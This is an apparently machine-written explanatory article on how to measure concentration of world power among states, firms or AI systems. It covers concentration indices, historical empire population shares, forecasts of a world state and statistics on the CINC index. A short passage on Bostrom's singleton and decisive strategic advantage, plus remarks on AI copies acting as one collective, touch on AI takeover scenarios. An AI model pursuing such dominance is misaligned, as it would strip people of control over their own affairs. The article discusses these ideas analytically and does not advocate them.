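# How much of the world's power one state, firm or group of AI systems holds, and how to measure it

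## What it means to hold a share of world power

World power is concentrated to the extent that one actor or a few hold the ability to shape events across the world. Political scientists have mostly studied this among states, by comparing the armies, industries and populations of the great powers. Economists have studied concentration among firms, by measuring how much of a market the largest sellers have. Both kinds of research are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few companies in a few countries own much of the hardware that advanced AI runs on, and because AI may come to do work that armies, firms and governments have always needed people to do.

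The central quantity is the largest share, which is the fraction of the world's power held by the collective that has the most. A collective is a set of people or AI systems that acts as one unit for the purpose at hand, such as a state, a firm or an alliance. Before anyone can measure the largest share, they have to decide what power is, what the world total consists of and who counts as one actor. Reasonable people decide these questions differently, and their choices can change the number a good deal.

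### Power to produce results and power over others

Many definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the probability that an actor within a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs widen Weber's definition to the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours, including against the resistance of others. Under this definition, a country that wipes out a disease has exercised power even if nobody opposed it, whereas Weber's wording requires some resistance to overcome.

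The wider definition covers both power to produce results and power over people, which behave differently as they grow. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) finds both in the work of Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain some future good. This is power to produce results, and the definition leaves open whether anyone else loses by it. In *Elements of Law* he described power over people, writing that power is only the excess of one man's power above another's, since equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern definition of power over people in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

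Power to produce results can grow for everyone at once. Suppose a country makes 40 units of goods in a world that makes 100, and later makes 60 in a world that makes 200. Its ability to feed, house and equip people has risen by half, while its share has fallen from 40 to 30 percent. A share of this kind of power is a fraction of a total that can grow, so a falling share need not mean that anyone is worse off.

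Power over others is closer to a fixed sum. Read cites two theorists of international relations on this point. Robert Gilpin held that one state's gain of power is necessarily another's loss, even when both grow richer, and John Mearsheimer argued that each state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power. On their view, the country in the example has lost power. The word "share" also fits less well here, because an actor with 60 percent of the means may prevail in a contest over a single decision and so get the whole decision rather than 60 percent of it.

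Read himself thinks the fixed-sum view is too narrow, because it cannot explain relations that mix conflict with cooperation, such as the rule-bound competition of a democracy. The reference entry *collective and distributive power* explains a related distinction that the sociologist Talcott Parsons drew in 1960. He separated A's power over B, where one side's gain is the other's loss, from the power A and B gain against a third party by cooperating. A and B do gain from this cooperation, but the world total includes the third party, so its loss must be counted too. Only gains that cause no one a loss, such as better crops or fewer wars, make the total larger.

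Anyone who claims that a country or company has some percentage of world power therefore needs to specify whether they mean power to produce results or power over others. Shares of output or computing capacity describe the power to produce results. Inferring power over others from those shares requires a further argument about how the owner uses the output or capacity and how everyone else responds.

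### Four sources of power and no common unit

Power also has different sources. The sociologist Michael Mann, in a history of power he began publishing in 1986, distinguished four: ideological, economic, military and political. Domhoff explains Mann's categories in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations concerned with meaning, norms and ritual, and the Catholic Church is the most prominent historical example. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming natural materials. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the regulation of a territory, which is the state's particular role.

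Mann kept military and political power apart, although many theorists treat armies as an arm of the state. According to Domhoff, Mann did so for historical reasons. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most later ones did not control all the armed forces on their territory. Armies outside state control sometimes made conquests, and generals have overthrown the governments they officially served. Stead and Hobbs use similar categories for AI, dividing power into economic, political, military and epistemic (control over facts and knowledge). An AI company might have a very large share of one kind of power and almost none of another.

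Mann argued that the four kinds of power are overlapping networks of people and organisations, not dimensions of a single social whole. These networks reach over different distances. For most of history military power extended further than economic or political power, and economic networks overtook it only in recent centuries. Actors can also turn one kind of power into another, as when a rich man buys office or a church raises an army. Domhoff therefore compares power to energy, which also has no primary form. The comparison fails for measurement, because physicists can convert heat into motion at a fixed rate and express both in joules, but nobody has a fixed rate of exchange between tank divisions, believers and bank deposits.

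A single number for world power therefore requires a choice of weights, and that choice can change which state ranks first. Suppose state X has 40 percent of world output and 20 percent of world military strength, while state Y has 25 percent of output and 45 percent of military strength. With equal weights, X scores 30 percent and Y scores 35. If output counts for three quarters of the total, X scores 35 and Y scores 30, though neither state has changed. The Pardee Center's *IP Equations*, the documentation for a forecasting model called International Futures, notes much debate among analysts over which components belong in a measure of power and how to combine them. The index that political scientists use most, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), averages a state's world shares in six quantities, which is itself a choice to weight them equally.

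### Who counts as one actor

The next difficulty is deciding what counts as a single actor. Stead and Hobbs report that in the first quarter of 2026 the chip designer Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of global AI computing capacity. That capacity could be assigned to three firms, to the United States, or to the United States and its allies. Suppose, for illustration, that the three companies hold exactly two thirds in equal parts. If each firm is its own actor, the largest share is about 22 percent. If the American state can direct all three, the largest share is 67 percent. Chip supply raises the same problem, because an American firm designs most of the AI chips but depends on factories in Taiwan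 to make the advanced ones. A coalition that included both places would have more control over the supply than either has alone.

A set of actors is a collective if it acts as one unit for the purpose at hand, though it is not always clear whether it does. A government may be able to tax a company, restrict its exports and compel it to supply the army, and for those purposes the company's capability is partly the state's. But the same company may set its own prices, choose its own research and fight the government in court. In the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs describe as a warning shot of power-concentration risks to come, an American firm and the American state were plainly not one actor. Similarly, a million copies of one AI model that work for a million customers are not a collective merely because they are copies, but they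 would become one if they pursued a common aim together.

An actor's share of power depends as much on what is counted in the total as on what is counted as part of the actor. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives an example from business. In testimony to Congress in 2020, Jeff Bezos put Amazon's share at less than 1 percent by taking the whole $25 trillion of global retail as the market. A narrower market would have given a much larger share for the same sales.

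*A Generalized Index of Concentration* (Taagepera and Ray, 1977) gives the geopolitical example of two isolated continents, each with one country that holds all the power on it. Concentration is complete on both continents. When they make contact and become one system, measured concentration drops sharply, even though neither country has become weaker. The paper's other example is Austria from 1939 to 1944, after Germany had annexed it. Austria could be counted as a state with zero power or not counted as a state at all, and the choice changes some indices of concentration but not others.

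### Measures of concentration

Let there be *N* actors, and let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N be their shares of some total, written as fractions that add up to 1. Four measures will do for most purposes:

- Largest share = the highest of the p values
- Concentration index, *H* = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²
- Effective number of actors = 1 / *H*
- Ray-Singer index = √[(*H* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)]

Economists call *H* the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Competition authorities usually express shares as percentages rather than fractions, so a market with a single firm scores 10,000, the maximum, in the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. ProMarket (2024) notes that the same index on a scale from 0 to 1 is less common in official documents. On that scale, *H* is the probability that two units of the total, picked at random with replacement, belong to the same actor. Because the shares are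 squared, large actors have most of the influence on the result and very small ones have almost none.

The effective number restates *H* in a more intuitive form. It comes from the study of party systems, where researchers divide 1 by the sum of squared vote or seat shares (Casal Bértoa, *Effective Number of Parties*). A result of 4.14 means the system is as fragmented as one with 4.14 equally sized parties. Trinity College Dublin warns against using the effective number as a stand-in for the real number of parties, and the warning also applies to states and firms.

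The Ray-Singer index measures concentration on a scale that is the same for any number of actors. The lowest possible value of *H* is 1/*N*, so three equal states score 0.33 and five score 0.20. This matters for comparisons over time. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, Ray and Singer wanted to compare the major powers from 1816 to 1965, when there were sometimes five of them and sometimes eight. They divided the standard deviation of the shares by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of actors, which gives 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one actor has everything. The index remains in use. The Pardee Center calculates it as an alternative to looser labels such as "bipolar" and "multipolar", and Bunyavejchewin, Thavornyutikarn and colleagues, in *Measuring the concentration of military power in the international geopolitical system*,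 applied Singer's method to military indicators alone.

Suppose four actors, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the total. The squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to an *H* of 0.30. The effective number is 1/0.30, or 3.3. The Ray-Singer index is the square root of (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.26. The largest share is A's 40 percent.

If B and C form an alliance that acts as one, the shares become 50, 40 and 10 percent. The alliance now holds the largest share, although A's share hasn't changed. *H* rises by twice the product of the two merged shares (2 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.12), to 0.42. If B and C have promised only to defend each other, however, they may count as a single military actor and still be rivals in trade. A would then keep the largest economic share but lose the largest military one.

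The table adds three further variations on the example.

| Shares (percent) | Largest share | Concentration index | Effective number | Ray-Singer index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| 50, 40, 10 (B and C allied) | 50% | 0.42 | 2.4 | 0.36 |
| 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 (each actor split in half) | 20% | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.17 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 (a powerless fifth actor) | 40% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
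| 52, and eight actors with 6 each | 52% | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.46 |

The row with a powerless fifth actor shows the Austrian problem. Adding that actor leaves *H* and the effective number unchanged but raises the Ray-Singer index from 0.26 to 0.35. Adding 196 powerless states to the original four would raise it to 0.54. Ray and Singer would defend the increase, since the same power now lies with a smaller fraction of the members. But the index is safe to use only when the analyst has a good reason for the list of actors, as with an agreed set of great powers. Composite measures have a related weakness. *Measuring national power* (2004) finds that changes in the comparison group create errors in CINC scores.

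The last row matters most for questions of control. One actor with 52 percent and eight with 6 percent each produce the same concentration index and effective number, to two significant figures, as the original four. But the largest actor in the last row holds more than all the others combined, which no actor in the first row does. An average over the whole system can't show this difference, so the largest share and the name of its holder should be reported with any index of concentration.

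### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines the extreme case, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not set a percentage of world power that the agency must hold.

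Bostrom means "agency" very broadly. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. He even allows for one that forms because all advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values, or because a self-enforcing moral code spreads everywhere. A singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so its resources could be spread quite evenly. If A, B, C and D set up a federal government strong enough to meet Bostrom's conditions, their shares could stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. But an actor with 90 percent of the world's resources would not be a singleton if the remaining 10 percent included weapons that could destroy it.

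In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An actor holds this advantage, whereas a singleton is a way of organising the world. Such an advantage can lead to a singleton. Bostrom argued in 2005 that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. But the holder might decline to use its advantage, and a singleton could form by agreement without any actor being dominant beforehand. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the setting, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction.

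### From resources to outcomes

Power is defined by what an actor can bring about, but most available figures on AI measure what an actor owns or sells. The Pardee Institute similarly treats power as a state's potential to realise its desired outcomes. A claim about AI and world power has to cover all four stages that link what an actor owns to what it brings about: resource, capability, influence and outcome.

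Suppose a company has 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its chips are a resource. They become a capability when the company has the electricity, engineers and software to use them productively, and a rival with fewer chips and better methods might get as much done. Capability becomes influence when it changes what other people do, as when customers come to depend on the company, a government gives way to it, or an opponent backs down. Others can limit this influence by buying the same services elsewhere, copying the technology, regulating the company or banding together as B and C did. Influence leads to an outcome when the changed behaviour brings about what the company wanted, which may not happen even when everyone complies.

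It is also hard to infer power from outcomes. A company may get the law it wanted because legislators already favoured it for their own reasons, and the outcome is then evidence of luck rather than power. To tell the two apart, one has to ask whether the company would still have got the law if the legislators had wanted something else.

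## Historical counts: the population ruled by the largest empires, and where headcount misleads

For most of history, land and people are the only sources of power that researchers can count. Measuring concentration requires a world total, and Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, pointed out that nobody can define one for leadership or efficient organisation. Economic output has a known world total today, but figures for the distant past are highly speculative. Taagepera therefore used only area and population. In his view, a large and populous state may or may not be powerful, but a very small one rarely is.

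The population proxy treats a collective's share of the world's people as an estimate of its share of the world's power. Historians' estimates make a rough calculation possible for about five thousand years of history.

### The largest shares on record

Achaemenid Persia, the empire that Cyrus the Great founded in the sixth century BCE, has the highest commonly cited share of the world's population. According to Guinness World Records' *Largest empire by percentage of world population*, it ruled 49.4 million of the world's 112.4 million people around 480 BCE, or 44 percent.

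Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026), a more recent and much broader count, lays the outlines of historical states over a gridded map of past population and adds up the people inside each outline, year by year. It gives each state's peak headcount but not its share of world population. The table below divides those headcounts, and a few others, by approximate world totals for the period, so its shares are rough.

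| State | Date | Subjects (millions) | World (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | about 480 BCE | 17 to 49 | 100 to 200 | 9 to 49% |
| Han China | first centuries CE | 51 to 58 | 255 | 20 to 23% |
| Rome | first centuries CE | 45 to 54 | 255 | 18 to 21% |
| Song China | about 1100 | 74 | 390 | 19% |
| Mongol Empire | late 1200s | 120 | 400 | 30% |
| Qing China | 1800 | 330 | 890 to 980 | 34 to 37% |
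| British Empire | 1901 to 1913 | about 400 | 1,600 to 1,800 | 23 to 25% |
| India | 2026 | 1,500 | 8,300 | 18% |

The Chinese figures are less certain than they look. Taagepera used Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history to estimate that 35 percent of humanity lived on the territory of today's People's Republic in 200 CE. Other estimates for that year are closer to 25 percent. His figure of 37 percent for 1800 also covers the modern territory rather than the Qing state, although the two had similar populations. Random Lives attributes the 74 million to the Southern Song, but it dates that state from 1028, a century before the Song lost northern China, so the number may be for the undivided empire.

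China's large share of the world's population is still the most stable feature of the record. Taagepera found that the land within its present borders has been home to more than a quarter of humanity for most of the time since 400 BCE. Its 21 percent share in 1995 was the lowest in at least 1,300 years.

Empires rank differently by land area than by population. Around the year 800, the Tang empire in China had about 50 million of the world's 220 million people, while the Islamic Caliphate had about 34 million on roughly twice as much land. In *From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) distinguish dense "people empires" such as China from thinly settled "area empires", which nomadic horsemen built. They also calculate that by the year 1 the top five empires together held half of the world's people on a tenth of its dry land.

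Britain's share of the world's population depends on which territories are counted as one actor. Live Science's *What was the largest empire in the world?* gives Britain a quarter of 1.6 billion people in 1901, and a common figure for 1913 is 412 million, or 23 percent. Both figures include India. Random Lives counts the British Raj as a separate state, with 450 million people at its peak, which leaves the Kingdom of Great Britain with 77 million. When it groups territories by ruling family instead, the British royal house reaches 670 million.

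### How soft the Persian figure is

The Guinness figure is poorly sourced. Sean Manning, who researched the empire's population for his master's thesis, traced the figure's history in Book and Sword's *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*. In September 2011, Wikipedia's list of largest empires gave 49.4 million subjects without a source. The list put the empire's share of world population at 20 percent, citing a book by Barry Strauss, who had estimated 20 million subjects in a world of 100 million. By September 2013, someone had changed the world total to 112.4 million and attributed it to an encyclopaedia article on Darius the Great that doesn't mention world population. Dividing 49.4 million by 112.4 million gives 44 percent.

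Other estimates of the empire's population are much lower. McEvedy and Jones put it at 17 million in 400 BCE, and Aperghis put it at 30 to 35 million in 350 BCE. The historian Bret Devereaux used about 25 million, and told Manning he had roughly split the difference between them. Manning thinks Aperghis used more evidence and better methods. No census survives for any significant part of the empire, and in many regions archaeologists have not tried to count villages or measure towns.

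The world total is not much better known. One commenter on Manning's article argued that modern estimates for 500 BCE are generally at least 200 million, because researchers have greatly raised their figures for the Americas, Africa and Southeast Asia. A blog comment is weak evidence, but its figure can serve as a high estimate.

| Subjects | World of 100 million | World of 112.4 million | World of 200 million |
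|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 17% | 15% | 9% |
| 20 million (Strauss) | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 25 million (Devereaux) | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| 35 million (Aperghis, upper end) | 35% | 31% | 18% |
| 49.4 million (Guinness) | 49% | 44% | 25% |

Some cells are less plausible than others, because the world total includes Persia's population. If the empire had 35 million people rather than 17 million, a world total of 100 million that assumed 17 million must also rise by 18 million, which makes the share 30 percent rather than 35. A share between 15 and 30 percent is easier to defend than 44 percent, and would make Persia comparable to Rome or Han China. Qing China around 1800 is the better candidate for the largest share of the world's population that any state has held.

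### The square-root pattern

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations*, found that from 3000 BCE to 1800 CE the most populous state's share of the world's people grew in proportion to the square root of world population. When world population quadrupled, that share roughly doubled. They call the pattern inexplicable. The share has fallen since 1800.

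The pattern is *s* = *k*√*P*, where *s* is the top state's share of world population, *P* is world population in billions and *k* is a constant. China's 37 percent share, when the world had about 1 billion people, sets *k* at 0.37. The formula is based on that single point rather than a statistical fit, but it matches earlier cases fairly well. For the year 1, when the world had 255 million people, it gives 19 percent, close to the estimates for Han China. Taagepera estimated that the world had around 14 million people just before Egypt's first states formed, and that those states had about 1 million, or 7 percent. The formula gives 4 percent. For Persia in 480 BCE, it gives 12 percent, less than a third of the Guinness figure.

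The pattern could not have lasted, because the formula puts the most populous state's share of humanity at 100 percent when world population is 7.3 billion, which the world passed about a decade ago. At 8 billion, the formula gives 0.37 × √8 = 1.05, or 105 percent.

In practice the formula had to fail sooner than that. If the top state's share grows with the square root of *P*, its headcount grows with *P* to the power 1.5, so each 1 percent of world growth requires 1.5 percent growth in the top state. At a share of 37 percent, the top state has to gain about 55 percent of all the additional people in the world. At a share of two thirds it has to gain all of them, and beyond that the population outside it must shrink. Under the formula, the share reaches two thirds when the world has 3.2 billion people, as it did in the early 1960s.

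Instead, the rest of the world grew faster than China. Taagepera noted that the river valleys where early states formed are now crowded, and that population has grown fastest in places that used to have few people. The colonial empires also broke up. India, now the most populous state, has about 18 percent of humanity, no larger a share than Rome or Han China had two thousand years ago.

A related rule has held up better. *How Top States Have Become Larger*, another chapter of the same book, reports that the most populous state's share of the world's people tends to be the square root of its share of the world's dry land. Qing China at its largest had 14.7 of the world's 133 million square kilometres outside Antarctica, or 11 percent, which predicts 33 percent of the people. India today has 2.4 percent of the land, which predicts 15 percent. The explanation is that states form where people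 already live, so a populous state's land is more densely populated than average. The rule does not apply to states that are the largest in area but not in population. The British Empire at its peak had about 27 percent of the land, for which the rule would predict 52 percent of the people, more than double its real share.

### Extrapolations to a single world state

Several researchers have extended such trends forward to the date at which one state would hold everything. In his 1997 article, Taagepera tracked the effective number of states over five thousand years. Counted by area, it fell from perhaps a million around 3000 BCE to 24 in 1995. Counted by population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. He fitted an exponential curve to each series, with *t* as the year CE:

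- Effective number by area = 1300 × e^(−0.0019*t*)
- Effective number by population = 31 × e^(−0.0008*t*)

The first curve reaches 1 around the year 3800 and the second around 4300. Taagepera compared these dates with earlier projections by Raoul Naroll, Robert Carneiro and Louis Marano. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) coded the political integration of 289 archaeological cases, fitted a quadratic curve to 12,000 years of change, and concluded that a world state will probably appear by the year 5000. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) repeated the calculation with effective numbers and combined the result with estimates from the largest state's size, which gave a date of about 4600.

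| Projection | What it extends | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | sizes of past empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | number of political units | about 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | area of the largest empire | about 3500 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | political integration | by 5000 |
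| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| *How Top States Have Become Larger*, 2024 | largest state's share | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |

The predicted dates for a world state differ by three thousand years, which is already a reason to doubt them. The earliest ones also look less plausible now. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink. It broke up in 1991, and Russia kept about three quarters of its area and half of its population. Carneiro himself became more cautious. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, he estimated that the number of independent political units had fallen from about half a million in 1500 BCE to 193. He called the trend almost irresistible, but in an interview published with the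 lecture he said he thought a world state would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands.

The population trend is the weakest of them. According to Taagepera, the effective number by population had fallen to about 5 by around the year 100 and has been roughly constant since. It was 5 again after 1800, then rose to 15 by 1995, while his fitted curve gives about 6 for that year. The long decline therefore comes mostly from the first three thousand years of the series. Land has continued to concentrate for longer, but Taagepera argued that this may also stop. Past empires often set size records by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra, and states have now divided up all such land except Antarctica, so any new record requires taking territory from another state or merging with one.

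In a review of the 2024 book, Gleditsch objects that it leaves out a change in international norms. Before 1945 states commonly accepted conquest as a way to acquire territory, and since then they have mostly treated existing borders as protected. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially in that time, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* takes the opposite view, describing a continuing trend towards larger political units, visible in the succession of leading states from the Dutch to the British to the United States and in the growth of international organisations. But the United States doesn't govern most of the people it influences, so this argument concerns influence rather than the number of subjects.

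Smooth curves also hide sudden changes. The area of the largest states jumped in about 3000 BCE and 600 BCE, and perhaps again in about 1600 CE. Taagepera linked the jump of 600 BCE to government at a distance, which Persia achieved partly by sending messages through relay stations. The largest state had never covered more than 1.1 million square kilometres before that jump, and it has never covered less than 2.3 million since. Some of the underlying entries are doubtful, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) questions a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres around 585 BCE. Removing that entry would only delay the jump by a few decades, since Persia soon reached 5.5 million. Extrapolating from the average pace cannot predict when another such change will come, or whether it will favour large states. Taagepera and Nemčok themselves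 write that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a hundred years.

### Britain and Qing China, 1839 to 1842

The most populous state is not always the most powerful. In 1839 Qing China had the world's largest population, some 400 million people, while the United Kingdom had about 27 million. The two went to war after Chinese officials confiscated and destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton, and Britain won. In the Treaty of Nanjing of 1842, China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars.

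Headcount is still a poor proxy for power in this war if Britain's Indian subjects are added to its own 27 million people. The empire included much of India, and Indian soldiers made up a large part of the British force. Random Lives puts the population under the East India Company at 280 million at its peak, which came later than this war. Adding all of them brings the British total to 307 million, still well short of China's.

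Britain won because it could concentrate its soldiers at one place after another faster than the Qing could respond. The Qing had perhaps 800,000 soldiers on paper, but they were garrison troops spread across a vast country, and moving them to a threatened coast took weeks or months. Britain had little more than 10,000 soldiers in China even at the end, but it could move them by ship. Steamers such as the *Nemesis*, an iron vessel with a shallow draught, could tow warships and attack forts far up the rivers. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and blocked the route that carried southern grain to Beijing. The court agreed to terms the following month.

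Britain's ships were backed by better organisation. The British state collected more revenue than the Qing state from about a fifteenth as many people, and it could borrow cheaply. Chinese commanders also sent the emperor false reports of victories, so he learned late how badly the war was going.

In the war, Britain secured a limited set of outcomes against resistance, on the coast and the great rivers, and the size of China's population did little to help its government prevent them. Britain did not become the ruler of China. The Qing dynasty lasted until 1912, and Britain could not have governed 400 million people with the force it sent. Headcount would have mattered far more if the British had tried to occupy the interior.

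### The Spanish conquests and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Random Lives puts the Aztec alliance at about 8.2 million people at its peak, and Carneiro put the Inca empire at some ten million. In the usual telling, these small European forces defeated empires of millions with steel, horses and guns.

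Most of the army that defeated the Aztecs was indigenous, though the usual account leaves this out. Cortés had the support of Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades, and of other peoples who resented Aztec tribute. At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar, and peoples such as the Cañari and the Huanca joined the Spanish against their Inca rulers.

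If the local allies count as part of the winning side, the case no longer shows a small population beating a large one. The Aztecs lost to a coalition that included a great many Mesoamericans. Spanish weapons and horses still mattered, as did the brigantines Cortés built to control the lake around the city. But the Spaniards' greatest advantage may have been political, since they gave the Aztecs' enemies a reason to act together and then took control of the result.

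Spain's home population complicates the comparison further. Random Lives gives the Crown of Castile 6.1 million people, fewer than the Aztecs had. The Crown of Aragon, which shared a ruler with Castile from 1516, adds at most 5 million. A combined Spanish population of about 11 million would exceed that of either American empire, so the proxy gives the right winner, but only by accident, because almost none of those people took part in the conquests. The proxy also includes all of the Aztecs' subjects in Aztec strength, though many had no wish to defend the empire and some were ready to fight it.

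### The East India Company

The East India Company is the clearest case of a firm that acquired the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a merchant with fortified trading posts on the coast of India. The Mughal Empire, which had up to 180 million subjects in the Random Lives count, tolerated the Company for the trade it brought. By the 1850s the Company governed 280 million people, more than a fifth of humanity.

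The East India Company's conquest of India began in Bengal, one of the richest provinces. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal. Clive had already made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders, who kept his troops out of the fighting. Powerful Indian bankers supported the plot. The Company then made Mir Jafar ruler, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect revenue in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces.

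The Company used the Indian taxes from that grant to hire Indian soldiers, whom it drilled and equipped in the European manner. It used them to win more territory, which brought in more taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men, only a small minority of them European. Regular pay was important to its success because many rival rulers could not pay their soldiers reliably. Indian states were also divided, and the Company could often fight one with the help of another.

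The Company ruled only a few towns in 1756, so a population count would have given it almost no share of power, but a count in 1856 would have given it one of the largest shares in the world. The later count doesn't explain the Company's power any better than the earlier one, because the Company gained its subjects by being powerful. Population share can be the result of power rather than its source, so a ranking by headcount looks more accurate after a conquest than it could have been before.

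The Company still depended on other people to control its territory. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied, and the Company's rule survived only with the help of British troops and of Indian soldiers who stayed loyal. It was also subject to Parliament, which began to regulate it in 1773, set up a government board to supervise it in 1784, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858. The British state could end the Company's rule by passing a law, even though the Company governed more than ten times as many people as lived in Britain.

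### What a headcount omits

Population limits a state's power because it caps the number of soldiers and taxpayers. When two states have similar economies and governments, the more populous one has an advantage. But people contribute to a state's power only through several further steps, and states differ greatly at each one.

Suppose state P has 100 million people who each produce 1 unit of goods a year. The government collects 5 percent of that output and can use a fifth of what it collects in a distant war, which comes to 1 million units. State Q has only 10 million people, but each produces 3 units, the government collects 15 percent, and half of that can reach the war, which comes to 2.25 million units. P has 91 percent of the two states' combined population but only 31 percent of the resources they can use in the war. Q's advantages in output per person, share collected and share usable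 are each at most threefold, but multiplied together they outweigh P's tenfold advantage in population.

Output per person is the easiest of these factors to measure. Taagepera calculated that the effective number of states in 1975 was 21 by area, 14 by population and 10 by gross national product. Output was more concentrated than population, and in different states. He noted in 1997 that India, then the second most populous country, did not rank second in either economic output or military strength. The United States today has about 4 percent of the world's people, a share that understates its power. Some researchers correct for this by multiplying a country's GDP by its GDP per person.

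Technology and organisation affect military reach and political control as well as output. A ship that can sail upriver against the wind lets attackers into an interior that numbers alone could otherwise have defended. Relay stations or a telegraph let a government command provinces that would otherwise act for themselves. These advantages can be temporary. Taagepera credits light cavalry with a crucial effect on the size of Middle Eastern states around 600 BCE, but it took about 400 years to have the same effect in China. During such a delay, a modest population with the new method may be able to do what a much larger one without it cannot.

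In any given place, a state can use only the part of its strength that can reach it. China's soldiers in the interior were of little use at Canton against Britain's navy, which would itself have been of little use in an inland province like Sichuan. A single figure for an actor's share of world power averages over the places where it is strong and the places where it is weak.

A state also can't count on everyone it rules to work or fight for it. The Japanese Empire reached 520 million people during the Second World War, the third-highest peak of any state in the Random Lives ranking and almost four times the population of the United States at the time. Many of them lived in occupied parts of China and Southeast Asia, where Japan had to use its own troops to hold them down. An empire's headcount includes reluctant and rebellious subjects as well as loyal ones. A count of AI copies would have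 a similar problem, so it would have to separate the copies that act for one owner from those that merely exist.

These cases are a biased sample, since they are famous partly because the smaller side won or seemed to. They show that headcount can fail badly as a measure of power and help explain why, but they can't show how often it fails. Estimating that requires a long list of wars and disputes, including the many unremarkable ones in which the bigger country got its way.

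## Statistical tests: how well national power indices predict who wins

A fairer test than looking at famous wars is to count how often the side with more measured power won across all recorded disputes between states. Most such tests use data from the Correlates of War project, which Singer (of the Ray-Singer index) founded in 1963. One of its data sets lists militarized interstate disputes from 1816 to 2014, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. A second data set estimates each state's resources in each year and supplies the figures for the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC).

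### How CINC turns resources into a share

The six quantities that CINC averages are military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. As Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, each state's share of a component is its fraction of the total for all states in that year:

CINC = (spending share + personnel share + energy share + steel share + urban share + population share) / 6

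The conversion to shares is needed because the raw data are in different units. In peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a version of the data for statistical software, energy is in thousands of coal-ton equivalents and population is in thousands of people. After the conversion, the scores of all states add up to 1, so the highest CINC score is the largest share.

The data in the latest release end in 2022. The table below shows the calculation for that year, redone with rounded public figures, so the results approximate the project's own scores. The urban row is the roughest because the project counts only people in cities above 100,000.

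| Component, 2022 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 39% | 13% |
| Military personnel | 7% | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 16% | 26% |
| Iron and steel | 4% | 54% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
| Total population | 4% | 18% |
| Average of the six | 12.7% | 23.5% |

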